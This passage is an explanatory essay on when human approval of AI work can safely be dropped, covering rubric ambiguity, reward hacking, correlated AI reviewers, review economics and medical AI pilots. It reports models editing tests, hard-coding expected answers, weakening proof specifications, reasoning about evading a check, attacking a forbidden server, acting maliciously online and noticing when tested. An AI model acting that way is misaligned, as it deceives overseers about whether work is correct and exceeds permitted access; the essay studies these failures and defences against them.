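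The same criterion can also work well for one task and badly for another. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who scored students' written answers agreed about as well on the conclusion as on other criteria in three tasks, but hardly agreed on the conclusion at all in a fourth. The total scores were more consistent because disagreements on separate criteria partly cancelled out. That doesn't help an approval gate that depends on one criterion, such as whether a summary leaves out anything important.

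Rewriting a rubric to make it clearer may not help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting without human scores as a guide increased AI judges' agreement with one another but not with people. A company that tests its criterion by checking whether several models give the same verdict could therefore become confident in a reading that its own staff don't share.

### A gate made from old reviews

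A team that can't say what its reviewers want could try to infer it from their past comments. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, did this for a team with an open-source codebase. Claude agents read 4,176 comments and review summaries by twelve reviewers, found about 300 patterns and reduced them to 57 checks. They set aside another 16 norms because code authors had pushed back on them at least once.

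The agents then applied the checks to about 500 recent changes. More than half would have failed at least one check. The checks found about 700 problems in all, and reviewers, including the AI bots the team already used, hadn't mentioned 71% of them.

| Type of check | Number of checks | Problems raised by people or bots | Problems raised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as how to measure usage | 12 | 75% | 43% |
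| Style | 11 | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Mechanical rules a program can check | 26 | 10% | 5% |

Reviewers were worst at the rules that are easiest to automate. They did best on judgement, though the table probably overstates how well they did there, because the checks came from their own comments and the agents could see what they had said about each change. In 65 cases, a reviewer objected to a problem in one change but let the same problem through in another.

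This is a strong argument for an automatic gate only if the missed problems mattered. Claude traced 345 of them and found that someone later had to fix the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code of the same size. Cate had followed the changes for at most six weeks and counted only bugs, so the problems could still make the code harder to work with later. But the gate would have held up more than half of the team's changes, with little sign so far that this would prevent bugs.

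Past reviews show what reviewers objected to, which isn't always what the team has agreed on. Only half of the reviewers ever raised the architecture rule that came up most often. Before automating a rule like that, the team has to decide whether it wants the rule. Cate, who used to work at Google, thinks Google's style guide helped mainly because nobody had to discuss style any more. An arbitrary rule can have the same benefit, as long as someone has the authority to choose it.

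### Limits in principle

Some gaps in the criteria would remain even if everyone agreed and took their time. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that in 1960 an American early-warning system reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought to allow for. Smith concluded that no proof can show that its model of the world includes everything that matters. Dickson later raised a similar objection to guaranteed safe AI.

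The argument explains how verified software can still fail, as the agents' SPARK encryption code did. It doesn't show that a human approver would do better, because people also work from a model of the world. People did do better in 1960, partly because they knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. That fact had nothing to do with radar, and a preset criterion can use only the information that someone has connected to it.

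The test-oracle problem is the lack of a practical oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is right for a given input. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs have this problem, often because people wrote them to find an answer they didn't know. A program that forecasts next week's weather is an example, since nobody can look up the right answer today.

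Without an oracle, it's hard to confirm that an output is right, but testers can still have a machine reject many wrong outputs by checking how outputs relate to each other. For example, nobody may know how long a parcel to a remote island should take, but an extra day in transit shouldn't make it arrive sooner if everything else stays the same.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares AI objectives to contracts. Economists have long accepted that contracts leave things out, because people can't foresee every situation and some terms would cost too much to write or be impossible for a court to verify. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its way. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because laws and social norms fill in what the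 contract leaves out, while the robot has only its reward to guide it.

Their comparison suggests that gaps in a specification are normal and not always a sign of carelessness. But people rely on incomplete contracts every day, and most of those contracts never reach a court. An approval gate should be judged by how often the gaps matter and what happens when they do. Models can also learn to fill some of the gaps. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria roughly measure this ability, and the scores suggest that models have only partly learned it.

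### Finding out whether a task is ready

A team can learn a lot by trying to write the criterion for finished work. It could take 50 past outputs, including some that caused trouble, and have two people with authority over the result judge each one independently. The two could then discuss every disagreement and note whether they resolved it.

Two people checking the same 50 delivery dates for the online shop might disagree about four because only one of them knew about the Sunday deliveries. After a minute's conversation they agree on all 50 and add Sunday deliveries to the criterion. If they check 50 apology emails to customers, they might disagree about the tone of 15 and still disagree an hour later. Wording the criterion better won't resolve that disagreement. A manager can impose a house style and accept that some colleagues will dislike it, or a person can keep approving the emails.

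Next, someone who didn't write the criterion should test whether it accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, as the auditors did in SWE-Proof. For the delivery dates, they might try a function that always answers "one year from now", and then a correct date for an order placed at midnight in another time zone. They should also check that the machine can get the facts it needs, such as whether the warehouse delivers on Sundays.

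The team should then try the criterion on 50 new outputs that weren't used to write it, and ask the same two people to look for anything it got wrong. Reasons that nobody has mentioned before matter most, because they show that the criterion still has gaps. If any come up, the team should add the missing requirements and try another batch. If several batches produce no new reasons, the task is probably ready for a trial, as long as unfamiliar cases, such as an order from a country the shop has never served, still go to a person.

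## Whether the checks hold when AI systems learn to pass them

A criterion that sorts trial outputs correctly can do worse once an AI system starts trying to meet it. Suppose the online shop's tests miss 5% of wrong date functions. A single wrong function then has a 5% chance of passing. But if the agent can keep trying, and each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes is about 40%, even though the tests are the same and the agent hasn't cheated.

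In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from tests, training strengthens whatever passes them, including tricks. Passing a check without doing what its author wanted is called gaming the check, or reward hacking.

### Why a useful proxy stops working

Tests are a measurable proxy for what people want. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between passing tests and making its code readable. The team values the result at the hours spent on tests multiplied by the hours spent on readability, but it rewards the agent only for passing tests.

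| Hours on tests | Hours on readability | Hours unused | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, more work on the tests makes the program more valuable, so a team that evaluated the proxy at this stage would conclude that it works. After that, the agent can improve its test score only by spending less time on readability, and the program's value collapses.

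Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy for what people value eventually makes the overall result arbitrarily bad. They assume that the things people value compete for limited resources and that the proxy leaves out at least one of them. The outcome can be better if people keep revising the proxy.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as safe to optimise if a higher proxy score never comes with a worse result on the true goal. If the system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, a non-trivial proxy is safe only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true goal does. Safe proxies are easier to find when the system has only a few options, which is an argument for limiting what an agent can do as well as checking its work.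 Neither result predicts how often a real system will game a real check.

### How often models game tests

One way to measure gaming is to set tasks that no model can pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For example, one function should have returned 2 for a certain input, but the altered test passed only if it returned 3. They told the model to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, so every pass was a case of gaming.

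OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from large software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer the test required, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

Newer models seem to game checks less. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and 20% when it was instructed not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

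OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models extremely hard security tasks. A nearby server held the answer, but the models had no permission to attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs, and its successor, Astra, did so in none. Astra also received fewer flags for reward hacking when OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks.

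In another, less reassuring test of Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute simulated hard security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as submitting harmful code to an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

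In all these tests, honest success is impossible or very unlikely, so agents should game checks much less often in ordinary work. But a team relies on its checks most when the agent can't do the task, which is also when the agent has the most to gain from gaming them.

### Proving an easier claim

A proof leaves no untested inputs for a model to exploit, but the model may be able to edit the specification to make it easier to meet.

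Suppose a function must find the first place where a number appears in a list, or report that it isn't there. The specification has two main conditions. First, if the function returns a position, the number must be at that position. Second, the number must not appear earlier in the list, or anywhere in the list if the function reports "not found". If a model deletes the second condition, a function that always answers "not found" passes. The verifier would correctly certify this useless function, because it meets the specification the model submitted.

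Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to prevent this when they used a verifier's results to train models in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. A model could pass the verifier by weakening what the function must deliver, by narrowing the inputs the function must handle, or by telling the verifier to assume the claim, as the SPARK agent did.

One defence is to keep the original specification where the model can't change it. After each submission, a program extracts the specification from the model's code and compares it with the original, clause by clause. Changes in layout or comments don't matter, but the submission fails if any clause has been removed, added, weakened or strengthened. A second check searches for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof.

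Cheating scores lower than an honest failure. A full proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A proof of an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores −2 or less.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on one benchmark failed these checks, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell to almost zero during training. This probably means the model mostly stopped cheating, but the rate would also fall if the model had found a trick that the checks don't detect.

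Comparing the specification with the original makes such tricks difficult, because any change counts as a failure. The search for forbidden commands is weaker because it depends on a complete list. In one training run, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model added an assumption and the verifier accepted the proof. The search caught the assumption, and the model then reasoned about whether a differently worded one would go undetected.

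Ma and colleagues also had the model fix the real software, and checked its fixes with tests it never saw. The share of fixes that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training, which is good evidence that the model learned something useful. But the share of tasks with a complete proof was higher, reaching 88.1%. The proofs were about a simplified version of the software, so a model could prove that version correct and still get the real fix wrong.

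### The sum for two reviewers

Many teams add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If their misses are correlated, the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two models' shared errors gives the joint miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

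Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Out of 1,000 errors | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers catch | 810 | 855 |
| Only one catches | 180 | 90 |
| Both miss | 10 | 55 |

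The first reviewer misses 100 errors. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of them, but the correlated one catches only 45.

Correlations between real models are often nearly this high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time. These items were unusually ambiguous, and "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so models may do better on questions with clear answers.

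Models can fail together even on questions with clear answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%. The finding rests on just 17 problems, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. But it suggests that a team with many reviewers should count how often they all fail, because correlations between pairs can make the group look safer than it is.

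The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, using readings of the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that share rose slightly.

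A second reviewer's accuracy matters as well as its independence from the first. Suppose a team's second reviewer misses 10% of errors, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's. If the team replaces it with a less similar model that misses 30% and has a correlation of 0.2, the share of errors that both reviewers miss rises slightly, from 5.5% to about 5.7%.

### What AI reviewers miss together

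Combining different AI reviewers can still catch many more errors than using one alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

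All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plan in advance and reported everything they measured. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them, but no system flagged their absence. If the systems' misses had been independent, there would have been less than a 2% chance that even one of the 100 errors was missed by every system.

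Omissions were also the most common fault in the specifications that models wrote for SWE-Proof. Adding more models may not help much with errors like these. A checklist might help, since a program can confirm that a required statement is present, but someone has to know which statements to require.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the 93 looks better than it is. The eleven systems in the main ranking together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates or pointed out real problems in the original papers, but someone would have to sort through them. Also, an AI judge decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

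In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, correlations between the errors that six reviewing systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. This fits Litvak's result, since with correlations in that range a second system can catch many errors that the first missed.

The developer paddo had models from other companies review code changes that Claude had already passed, and logged that 29 of the 51 reviews found at least one serious bug. But 12 of those 29 reviews were of a single large change, some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from using a different model.

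### Defences and their costs

The simplest way to stop an agent from gaming a test is to hide the test, as StrongDM does with many of its scenarios. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero. But models also solved fewer ordinary tasks, because tests help a programmer understand what the code should do.

Hidden tests are less useful for detecting gaming afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge detected clear cases of gaming very well and that hidden tests added little. But AI judges do worse on complicated code. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of gaming on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects.

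A hidden test also becomes less secret each time someone tells the agent why it failed. In ImpossibleBench, letting models retry with feedback raised their average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average rate of gaming the tests from 33% to 38%.

A team can instead let the agent read the tests but not edit them. This preserves most of the agent's performance and works well against models that cheat mainly by changing tests. But it doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Someone else has to update the tests when the requirements change, so the shop's agent could add Sunday deliveries to the code but not to the tests.

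Letting models stop and flag a task for a person can also reduce gaming. This cut GPT-5's rate of gaming from 54% to 9%, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. It also requires a person to be available to deal with the flagged tasks.

Deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, are harder to influence than an AI reviewer because no explanation from the agent can change a calculation. They can check only what a program can calculate or look up, and they help only if they run. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code tools to fetch cited papers, but it fetched none when checking the astrophysics papers and caught 27% of the planted citation errors. Their own system, which has to fetch the cited papers, caught 47%. Fetching gave no advantage on the machine learning papers, which the models seemed to know better.

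The extra checks add expense and time. The system that fetched papers cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with detailed instructions averaged $0.55 and two minutes.

A team can also compare the agent's program with one that somebody else wrote. This works for programs that should give identical answers, such as two delivery-date functions, but not for apology emails. Such a comparison revealed the SPARK agent's swapped SSH values when its code failed to communicate with OpenSSH. Agents make a second version easy to write, but if both versions come from the same ambiguous specification, they may give the same wrong answer. Older software that people already rely on is a better comparison, if it exists.

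### Telling whether a check still works

A rising pass rate can mean better work, more gaming or both. To tell which, a team needs a second measure that the agent hasn't trained on and gets no feedback from, such as a careful human review of some passing outputs. For example, the shop could compare 100 tasks from before and after a model update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that pass the tests | 70 | 95 |
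| Passing outputs that are right | 66 | 76 |
| Passing outputs that are wrong | 4 | 19 |
| Share of passing outputs that are wrong | 6% | 20% |

The new model is better, since it gets ten more tasks right. But although the pass rate is the highest yet, a pass is now much weaker evidence that the work is correct, and customers would see almost five times as many errors. The shop would have to improve the tests or bring back human review.

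The second measure works only as long as the shop keeps it out of the agent's training. If the shop trains the agent on the reviewers' findings, the agent may learn to satisfy the reviewers too, and the shop will need new reviewers or a different measure.

A team can also test its checks by submitting worthless work. Ma and colleagues did this with hidden checks on the intermediate steps of a proof, submitting programs whose proof notes were true but useless. The obvious design let the verifier assume each step while proving it, and the useless notes passed most of the checks. A design that prevented this cut their pass rate by about two thirds.

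Impossible tasks can also expose gaming. If the shop occasionally adds a test that requires a delivery date before the order date, any pass is a sign of gaming. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the result can be treated like one from a test whose questions the model saw in training.

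Contradictions reveal some of an AI reviewer's errors even when no one knows the right answer. The shop could ask a reviewer whether a function ever schedules Sunday deliveries, and separately whether it never does. A reviewer that says yes to both must be wrong about one. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so only someone who knew the right answer could have caught the error.

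## How much evidence is needed before approval is removed

No set of checks catches every error, so a team that drops human approval will let through some errors that a person would have stopped. Keeping the approval takes time, and the team has to decide whether the missed errors or the lost time would do more harm.

### When review pays

A review is worth its cost when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an escaped error > cost of the review

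Suppose a review takes 27 minutes, and fixing an error that escapes review takes 600 minutes. A reviewer who catches every error saves time if more than 4.5% of outputs are wrong (27 ÷ 600). If the reviewer misses some errors, the error rate must be higher for review to save time.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Error rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 9% |
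| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | About 33% |

This is only an illustration, because the two costs come from a researcher's instructions to an AI reviewer, not from measurements, and Anthropic's testers were answering permission prompts rather than doing 27-minute checks.

The error rate should be the rate among outputs that have passed the automated checks. If those checks cut the online shop's error rate from 5% to 1%, even a perfect reviewer would spend 27 minutes on each remaining output to save an average of 6.

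The rule uses the average loss per error, which can be misleading. If 99 out of 100 errors lose an hour each and the other loses 900 hours, the average is about 10 hours. A reviewer who catches the 99 but misses the other one prevents only about a tenth of the total loss. The rule also leaves out other reasons for approval, such as when a company's auditors require a person's signature whatever the error rate.

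*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the source of the 27 and 600 minutes, tested whether an AI reviewer would follow this arithmetic. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked draft briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs and told the reviewer how often the drafts were wrong.

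When Lijo gave the true error rate, the reviewer roughly followed the rule. At 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, it always did. But it almost never checked just a few lines, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. At a 2% error rate, one lookup would have taken 3 minutes and saved nearly 4 on average.

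Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Based on the times its instructions assigned to lookups and errors, skipping lookups saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost 135. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% unverified but still didn't check anything.

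The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, so people or other models might respond differently. But a wrong error rate would mislead anyone who applied the rule, and a team can learn the true rate only by checking outputs.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a person checks 100 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of 100 correct outputs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Error rates above 3% are therefore implausible, but a rate of 1% or 2% is still plausible. In general, n independent cases without an error give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate.

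| Cases checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The roughly 100 changes in Intercom's pilot, none of which were reverted, are thus compatible with a revert rate of up to 3%. Whether that is low enough depends on the break-even rate. In Lijo's experiment, the model that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate was probably below 2.1%. Review was worthwhile only above the break-even rate of 4.5%, so the team in the experiment's imaginary company could have dropped it. However, the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of accounts, so they weren't fully independent and the true bound is somewhat higher.

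The bound also assumes that whoever checks the outputs finds every error. If they find only half, 100 cases with no detected errors provide only as much evidence as 50 would with perfect checking, and the bound doubles to 6%. If they find 13.6%, the bound rises to about 22%. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence for removing human approval if the reviewer was tired and likely to miss errors.

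A trial can continue after an error, but it will need more cases. With one error in n cases, the bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to keep it under 3% needs about 158 cases instead of 100. The team can't restart the count after each error and stop at the first clean run of 100, because a system that is wrong 3% of the time would eventually pass that test too, after about 670 cases on average. Restarting makes sense only if the team has changed the system, and then the earlier cases no longer count in its favour.

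For systems that must almost never fail, gathering enough evidence is infeasible. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini discussed aircraft software that should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that if all you know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. Other evidence, such as how carefully the developers worked, can add some confidence, but nobody knows how to use it to show that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours.

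Most AI workflows need far less reliability than that, but demonstrating even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes a lot of work. At 27 minutes each, 30,000 checks would take one person nearly seven years. Checking takes much less work when events reveal the right answer. The shop can compare 30,000 predicted delivery dates with the days the parcels arrived, without anyone reading the code, but it has no such record of whether its apology emails were tactful.

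A team that can't get enough evidence can reduce the amount it needs by limiting the harm each error can do. If the shop caps automatic refunds at $50, a wrong refund costs it at most $50, so it can tolerate a higher error rate and needs fewer cases to show that its error rate is within that limit.

### Letting the system decide only the easy cases

A team can also remove approval for only some outputs. Many models can give a confidence score for an answer. In selective automation, the system acts without approval when the score is above a threshold and sends everything else to a person.

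Suppose the shop has 999 past refund requests for which it knows the right decision. It runs the model on all of them and counts the errors at several thresholds.

| Confidence needed to act alone | Decided alone | Wrong | Sent to a person | Model's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 599 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 399 | 51 |
| 0.90 | 750 | 21 | 249 | 39 |
| None | 999 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

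The shop will accept a wrong decision from the system acting alone on at most 1% of all requests. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, gives a method for choosing the threshold. The shop adds one error and one case to its counts, as if the next request were sure to go wrong, and picks the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. A threshold of 0.95 gives an adjusted count of 10 errors in 1,000 cases, exactly 1%, while 0.90 gives 22, so the shop chooses 0.95.

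The 1% is a share of all requests, including those that people decide. Of the 600 that the system decides alone, 1.5% are wrong. The method also keeps the error rate under the limit only on average, so an unlucky sample of past requests can produce a threshold that is too low.

Sorting the requests makes human review more worthwhile, because the model's suggestions are wrong in about 13% of the cases people now see, up from 6%. At the costs in the earlier illustration, paying a perfect reviewer would be worthwhile for those cases but not for the 600 easy ones. Reviewers may also stay more alert when errors are common.

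All this assumes that past and future requests are interchangeable, so that nobody could tell from the requests themselves which came first. If customers learn that the shop refunds anything described as "crushed in transit", dishonest ones will start using those words. The model may then be wrong far more often at the same level of confidence.

Confidence scores can also be unreliable. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight combinations of instructions and settings. Accuracy was similar for all eight, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a rule that sends every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of answers with one combination and 41.0% with another. The score was the model's probability for one piece of its output, and when the model wrote out its reasoning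 first, that piece could come before the final answer. A threshold is therefore valid only for the exact setup it was chosen on.

Agreement between several runs is a common and somewhat useful substitute for a confidence score. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight combinations agreed, the main combination's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%. But all eight also agreed on 191 answers that differed from the human coders' answers. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, but a system that acts alone whenever its runs agree would get any others wrong without human review.

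### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is removing doctors' approval in stages. It temporarily waives some licensing rules for companies that want to test AI, and in 2026 it let two of them, Doctronic and Nolla Health, begin issuing prescriptions under these waivers. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla's writes new ones for mild to moderate acne.

| | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Later reviews |
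|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | A sample each week |

Nolla's stages are from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and Doctronic's are from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

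If Nolla's system makes no errors with its first 100 patients, its error rate could still be as high as 3% when it starts to prescribe alone. After another 500 cases without an error, that upper limit would fall to 0.5%. That seems reasonable for this task, because the system treats only adults, chooses only from a list of approved topical treatments, and sends patients who don't improve to a clinician. Nolla had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its chief medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the company says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations.

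Doctronic has more patients in each stage, but its task is much more varied. Its system covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. The drugs range from melatonin to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If most of the 250 take common blood pressure pills, a clean record will provide almost no evidence that the system handles apixaban safely.

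The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before and after doctors stop approving renewals, including how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass marks. Two of the first-stage measures, how many requests the system approves and how many reach the pharmacy successfully, don't measure safety. How often doctors agree with the system is more relevant, but it would be better evidence if some of them decided without seeing the system's recommendation.

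In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The state refused. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a doctor was still approving every renewal, each stage must show "consistent safety" before the next begins, and the state can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks. The doctor's approval was a good reason to refuse suspension in April. But without a pass mark, outsiders can't predict what result would stop the pilot from moving on, and officials will have to decide what counts as safe after seeing the data.

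About three months in, Utah had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated every disagreement between its system and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because benefits are mostly measured in later stages.

### A trial with 106,000 women

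MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial that found more cancers with less reading by radiologists, set a much higher standard. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

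A new screening method could find more cancers and still be unsafe if the extra ones are harmless and it misses some dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed, and they are discovered whether or not anyone agreed with the AI.

Lång's team published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Even with so many women, there were only about 175 interval cancers, so the true effect on them could be anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The AI narrowly met the criterion the team had set in advance,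 which allowed an increase of up to 20%.

MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second reader of most scans, but it didn't test dropping both readers, because a radiologist read every scan. Counting the interval cancers also took about two years of follow-up after the last woman's scan, and newer programs were available by then. Few companies could wait that long to approve a software agent, but a company can copy the trial's design by assigning cases at random, choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion, and setting the acceptable difference before it sees any results.

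### Which decisions to release first

The break-even rule favours starting with decisions where an error does little harm and someone can undo it, the same criteria AWS uses to sort actions into tiers. The need for evidence also favours common decisions, which produce a large sample quickly, and decisions whose errors show up within days, so that the team can measure its error rate before making thousands more decisions.

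The shop can justify removing approval more easily for delivery dates than for closing accounts over suspected fraud. It predicts hundreds of delivery dates a day, a wrong prediction rarely does lasting harm, and the parcel's arrival shows whether the prediction was right. Account closures are rare, and a wrong one can seriously harm a customer, who may leave without complaining, so the shop may not learn of the mistake.

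Each type of decision needs its own record. To show that its error rate is below 1% for each of ten types of refund, the shop needs about 300 error-free cases of each, or 3,000 in all. Pooling the types would reduce the total to 300, but the AI could then get one rare type wrong half the time without anyone knowing. Most teams will do better to remove approval for the most common type first and keep approving the others while they collect more evidence.

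The same applies when a company wants to extend a successful trial. Nolla's adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. A year of good results with adult acne would be a reason to run those trials, but doctors should still approve the AI's outputs at the start of each one.

### Sampling after release

Once nobody approves each output, a random sample is often the only way to find errors that don't cause complaints, but finding them this way is slow when the sample is small. If 2% of the shop's refund decisions are wrong and someone checks 20 a week, the chance of seeing at least one error in a given week is about 33%.

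The number of cases sampled matters much more than the percentage. If Doctronic renews 100 prescriptions in a month, a 5–10% sample is 5 to 10 cases, which at a 2% error rate has only a 10% to 18% chance of containing an error. If it renews 10,000, the sample is 500 to 1,000 cases, which is plenty. A fixed minimum sample size would protect patients better while the number of renewals is small.

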